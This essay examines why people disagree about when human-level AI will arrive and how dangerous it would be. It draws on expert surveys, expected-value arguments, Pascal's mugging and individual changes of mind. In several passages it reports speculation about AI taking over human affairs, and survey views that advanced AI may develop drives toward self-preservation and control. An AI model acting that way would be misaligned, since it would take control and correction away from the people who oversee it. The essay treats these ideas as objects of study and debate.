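The rule is as crude as Laplace's, and choosing the milestones in hindsight makes it cruder. It also gives the chance of any advance of that size, which might not be the one that human-level AI needs. Even if only one in ten advances as important as deep learning were enough to produce human-level AI, the second row would still imply about a 6 per cent chance by 2050.

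### Short code and enormous amounts of data

Language models are the best test so far of whether a simple method can produce broad ability. One model can do translation, chemistry and programming, though nobody builds a separate module for each. This should not have worked if every ability required its own design, as Minsky's theory seemed to imply.

The network may still develop many specialised mechanisms during training. Minsky could therefore be right about what a finished mind is like but wrong about what engineers have to design. Poggio Lab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that evolved and artificial intelligence must share principles that nobody has yet stated. The success of language models makes this more plausible, but the two kinds of intelligence could share some principles and not the one that lets a child learn so quickly.

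A child needs far less language than a model does. In Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, a repost of a June 2026 Wired story, a researcher named Reardon says a baby learns English from "a couple hundred thousand utterances". Even if a teenager has heard 100 million words, a model trained on 20 to 30 trillion word-sized pieces of text has received at least 200,000 times as much language. Reardon and his colleague Williams want to build an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less and keeps learning, but they have not worked out how.

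It is also uncertain whether AI developers have narrowed this gap. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data during training. He thinks much of their improvement came from broader and better data. If he is right, the simple method has worked because companies kept giving it more data, and it could struggle where good data are scarce.

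*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that people exaggerate this gap. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and how people behave, and a fair comparison would include that experience. Byrnes agreed about driving, but replied that AI still cannot do everything people can.

Inherited knowledge might explain part of the remaining gap. The whole genome holds 750 megabytes, while the largest models train on up to about 100 terabytes of text, more than 100,000 times as much. A child can't have inherited anywhere near that much information, but could have inherited inductive biases, the kind of built-in assumptions that make some networks well suited to photographs. These biases take little space and can replace a great deal of data.

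Researchers might discover such assumptions one by one, or train large networks to develop them, but nobody knows how many they would need, and a sceptic can reasonably think the number is large. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure that human-level AI requires thousands of inherited rules that nobody will reproduce by 2050, and gives a 30 per cent chance that a compact learning method would be enough. To keep their forecast for 2050 below 1 per cent, they would have to believe that, if such a method exists, researchers have less than about a 3 per cent chance of finding it in the next 24 years.

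## How these beliefs affect who works on AI risk

A forecast of 0.5 per cent and a forecast of one in a million both count as near zero, but they can lead to opposite decisions about whether to work on AI risk. Many people who choose between causes compare them by expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. For research that aims to stop human-level AI from causing a catastrophe, a simple version is:

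expected lives saved = chance of human-level AI × reduction in risk if it arrives × lives at stake

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million. If human-level AI arrives this century, the programme lowers the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point. With 8 billion lives at stake and everything else fixed, the value of the programme falls in proportion to the chance of human-level AI:

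| Chance of human-level AI this century | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $12.50 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $125 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $1.25 million |

Malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000. By that standard, someone who gives human-level AI a 0.1 per cent chance should fund the research, while someone who gives it one in a million should buy nets. The two options are equally good at one chance in 4,000, but that threshold depends heavily on how much the research lowers the risk. If the programme lowered it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the threshold would rise to 2.5 per cent. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance would then still fund the research, but someone who gives it 1 per cent would not.

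The formula leaves out the date. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2090 may think research today is premature, because nobody yet knows what kind of system researchers would have to make safe. The formula also leaves out how many people already work on the problem. Each of the first few researchers probably achieves more than the thousandth, so a sceptic can support a small field and oppose a large one. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes Scott Alexander's finding that prominent sceptics and believers largely agreed on what to do. Both groups thought a couple of bright people should start preliminary work, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research.

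In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) offer an argument for research that works only for people who already think human-level AI has a reasonable chance of arriving. They know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will halt, or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. The argument seems to need no probability, but without one, the lack of a compelling reason to rule something out would also justify preparing for an alien invasion.

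### Pascal's mugging

If the chance is one in a million, the research programme saves only 80 lives in expectation, but a supporter can raise that number by counting future people. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ people from ever living, the same programme saves 100 million lives in expectation, at a dollar each.

Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the bargain worthwhile on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Most people think he shouldn't, but they disagree about where his reasoning goes wrong.

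One proposal is to ignore any chance below some threshold, but the answer then depends on how a person divides up a risk. If a chemical plant has a million valves, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing this year, a manager who ignores every valve is ignoring a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fail. Another proposal is to limit how much any outcome can be worth, which stops the mugger from raising the reward for ever. But a limit low enough to protect Pascal may imply that saving a trillion people is hardly better than saving a billion.

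A third proposal is to lower the probability as the reward grows, since a stranger who claims power over a trillion lives is less believable than one who claims power over ten. This works well against the mugger, who can always invent a bigger number. It applies less clearly to AI risk, because nobody invented the possibility of a long human future to win an argument about AI. Still, very few people in history can have been in a position to affect 10¹⁶ others, so anyone who claims to be one of them needs unusually good evidence.

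This dispute matters mainly to people who think the chance of catastrophe is tiny but want to work on AI risk anyway. Most people in the field think the chance is higher. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the lowest was 5 per cent. If the risk is that high, protecting people already born is reason enough to act.

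Even if the risk is large, one person's contribution to reducing it can be tiny, as in Dylan Matthews's example of a $1,000 donation. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by an average of one in a million. Voters face similar odds of deciding an election, and few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. If all the researchers quit because their own shares were small, their large combined effect would be lost. Muggers have no such combined effect, because a million of them telling the same story would not make the promised reward any more likely to exist.

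Some very low forecasts may also come from treating ignorance as improbability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people mostly face ignorance about AI risk rather than randomness, and that probability is not always the best tool for it. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. A person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, but 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. Mathematicians call the first number belief and the second plausibility.

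A forecaster who counts only proven routes to human-level AI will give a much lower probability than one who counts every route that nobody has ruled out. This difference could explain part of the gap between forecasts, but it doesn't settle which forecast a donor should use. A donor who acted on plausibility alone would have to prepare for almost every disaster anyone can imagine.

### Forecasts inside and outside the field

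If people act on their forecasts, a larger share of people in AI safety than in AI research as a whole will expect human-level AI soon. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers expect it within 20 years. If 10 per cent of them take up safety work, but only 0.5 per cent of the others do, the safety field will have 100 people who expect human-level AI within 20 years and 45 who don't. That is 69 per cent of the field, compared with 10 per cent of all researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind or found new evidence.

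The summit survey fits this pattern. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance by 2033, and nobody named a year after 2045. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median expert on the LEAP panel chose 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a combined date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the question. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the summit respondents clearly did not include the most sceptical forecasters.

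One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them memos by leading proponents of those views, and then reported what they agreed on. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, someone who expects human-level AI in 2300 has little reason to attend a summit on existential risk, so the survey is better evidence of who joins the field than of when AGI will arrive.

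Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013, which makes the groups' answers easier to compare. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of that point, and how likely an existential catastrophe was in the long run. The dates and superintelligence figures below are medians, and the catastrophe figures are averages.

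| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |

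People at the AGI conferences had the earliest median date, as expected of people who had chosen to work on AGI. They also supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which helps to explain why the overall median was 2040 when the other three groups' medians were 2048 or later. Selection seems to have affected views about danger more than views about timing, since the groups' dates differed by only ten years while their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of four. The philosophy conference attracted many critics of bold claims about AI, yet its participants gave catastrophe three times the probability that the Greek researchers did.

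### People who refuse the question

Surveys can miss the strongest sceptics, who have the least patience with the questions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, gave a keynote at the philosophy conference but refused to take the survey. He told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and that discussing imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI.

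Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether other non-respondents felt the same. They picked 28 at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Three answered, all giving earlier dates than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though they called the sample very small. The sample was also poorly suited to finding people like Dreyfus, because the 25 who still did not answer may be the ones who objected to the survey.

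An older poll suggests how many sceptics there might have been. Participants voted live at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting. Of the 123 who answered, 41 per cent said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent chose "never" when asked by what year human-level AI would have an even chance of existing. The 2006 question set a much higher standard, which probably explains part of the difference. But sceptics could also ignore an emailed survey more easily than a live vote in the room.

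Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to these questions could support alarming conclusions.

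To illustrate his worry, suppose a researcher gives human-level AI a 0.1 per cent chance this century and thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. Their overall estimate of the extinction risk is 0.01 per cent. But if a survey question assumes the AI exists, they would answer 10 per cent, the same as someone who sees the same danger in human-level AI and is sure it is coming. The survey also asked when such machines would arrive, so a careful reader can combine the two answers, but newspaper headlines seldom reflect both.

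Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers. She suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Grace answered that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern.

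O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that the 2023 survey's wording made its findings less valuable. They criticise the survey for treating researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future and leaving no room for other ways of describing risk. In their own survey, from mid-2024, they asked 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI most worried them. Existential risk was named by 3 per cent, malicious use by 11 per cent and misinformation by 9 per cent.

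That 3 per cent is consistent with the 2023 result, in which half of the researchers gave extinction or something similarly severe a chance of at least 5 per cent. A person can take a 5 per cent risk seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening. The contrast shows how much the wording of a survey matters, since the subject looks central to the field when researchers estimate the probability of extinction but marginal when they name a single worry.

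O'Donovan and colleagues also directly test whether people who believe in AGI are more concerned about it. About half of their respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue human aims, as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. The concern was therefore rare even among believers. Those who didn't think AGI was inevitable were five times as likely as believers to name hype. However, the word "inevitable" doesn't specify a date, so someone who expects AGI in 500 years could agree.

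### Are timelines the main divide?

People have long disagreed about how dangerous human-level AI would be if it arrived. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom recount that about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

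Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 experts, which he began in 2011, separate the two beliefs more clearly. *Kruel AI Interviews* (AI Impacts, 2014) reports that 20 of them gave full answers about when there would be a 50 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median date was 2035. Yet most interviewees seem to have found human extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous", and Brandon Rohrer said less than 1 per cent.

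Kruel asked for the chance of extinction if someone had already built AI badly, meaning an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe, so long timelines can't explain those answers. Some interviewees also distinguished between extinction and losing control. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought some would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep them.

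The most detailed comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describe a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts, and a worried group of 11 experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Their median forecasts at the end were:

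| Question | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups almost agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing the second row by the first gives the rough risk of catastrophe once it exists, which is 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the worried group. Nearly all of the 170-fold gap therefore comes from disagreement about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and doubted that an AI could easily kill everyone. The worried group pointed out that the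 arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

Timing still matters in this disagreement, specifically the time between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world. The sceptics expected AI to dominate the world 405 years later than the worried group did. Because the sceptics spread the danger over many centuries, the two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were close. Many sceptics still considered their own figures for existential catastrophe worryingly high. A 0.12 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths, so people can take it seriously without relying on an argument like Pascal's mugging.

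Because the institute chose participants for their views on risk, the study can't show how common near-zero forecasts of human-level AI are. It does show that people can dismiss most of the danger without making such a forecast. Yann LeCun is another example. He runs a company that aims to build human-level AI, yet he puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

Among the leaders at the 2026 summit, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means the two answers share about 6 per cent of their variation. The link could be stronger in a group that included people with very long timelines. The leaders' timelines did affect what they wanted the field to do. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI from taking over, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less.

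*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs fell into two clusters, depending on what they thought AI is. People in the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

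Safety researchers and academics disagreed about whether AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but they disagreed more about the risks themselves. In Field's survey, the two groups differed by 1.3 points on a five-point scale on whether AGI was too far away, by 1.6 on whether people can always turn AI off, and by 1.7 on whether the risks are overstated. Of all respondents, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 per cent agreed with both.

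Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. And 58 per cent knew little or nothing about scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

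These figures only weakly support Field's explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and chose that work partly because of their views, so they may account for much of the correlation. Familiarity with the two safety terms Field tested also had no significant link to the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised topic in machine learning, were significantly more likely to hold that belief.

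### Belief and involvement

Some people probably join the field because they are worried about AI, and others probably become worried after joining. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two. Someone who gives human-level AI a 30 per cent chance by 2040 has a reason to read about AI risk, go to meetings and change jobs. After that, most of their colleagues share their view, and they hear the arguments for it far more often than those against. They also have something to lose by changing their mind. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate.

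Someone who expects no human-level AI for centuries has little reason to read the safety literature, and so may never see the arguments that might change their view. A researcher whose career depends on building more capable AI also has a motive to think it harmless.

Experiments suggest that a short period of engagement changes people's views little. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant difference in how their views changed. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, and by the end both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. *Subjective-probability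 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the institute's 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion with incentives to share the best arguments did not materially change either side's views.

These results make it unlikely that people acquire their beliefs about AI just by hearing the arguments for a few weeks. They don't rule out a larger effect from years among like-minded colleagues. Participants on both sides of the adversarial collaboration said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would be highly informative, which suggests that colleagues' opinions could produce such an effect.

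### Scott Aaronson and Douglas Hofstadter

Individual histories can show which change came first. In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI might exist within a century. But he thought it less likely than many enthusiasts did, and said that people still needed to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. He made his remark about thousands of years in 2009, in a conversation with Yudkowsky.

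Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that he changed his mind about AI during the pandemic, when he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. Only after that did he join OpenAI, for two years, to study what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. He now thinks he was wrong to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay the same.

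His estimate of the danger stayed low by the standards of his new colleagues. In 2023 he gave about a 2 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity while pursuing some goal of its own. He explained, as a joke, that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his friends in the AI risk community might consider sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might:

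√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

He thought catastrophes in which AI played some part were much more likely. His figure of 2 per cent is a tenth of the worried group's median in the adversarial collaboration, but he worked on safety anyway. He did so because he had come to believe that a technology he once thought might be thousands of years away had begun to arrive.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his beliefs at least as much. In Kim's 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he recalls expecting that it would take hundreds of years to build anything remotely like a human mind. He saw no reason in principle why computers could not rival people, but the goal seemed so distant that he "wasn't worried about it". Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, and later progress in Go, translation and conversation, gradually destroyed that confidence. When he tried to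 say how soon AI might eclipse humanity, part of him thought five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

Hofstadter kept criticizing AI in public well after he had begun to worry about it. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had expressed these fears in private since at least 2014, although people went on citing his attacks on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In an earlier interview, Quartz's *Q&A*, he denied that the AI of the time was intelligent but also feared that the field had taken humanity down a dangerous path. Anyone who used his criticism of particular systems to judge how soon he expected human-level AI could have badly misread him.

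Unlike Aaronson, Hofstadter did not say he had taken up work on AI risk. He told Kim that he saw no way of going back, that he thought about the subject practically every day, and that it depressed him.
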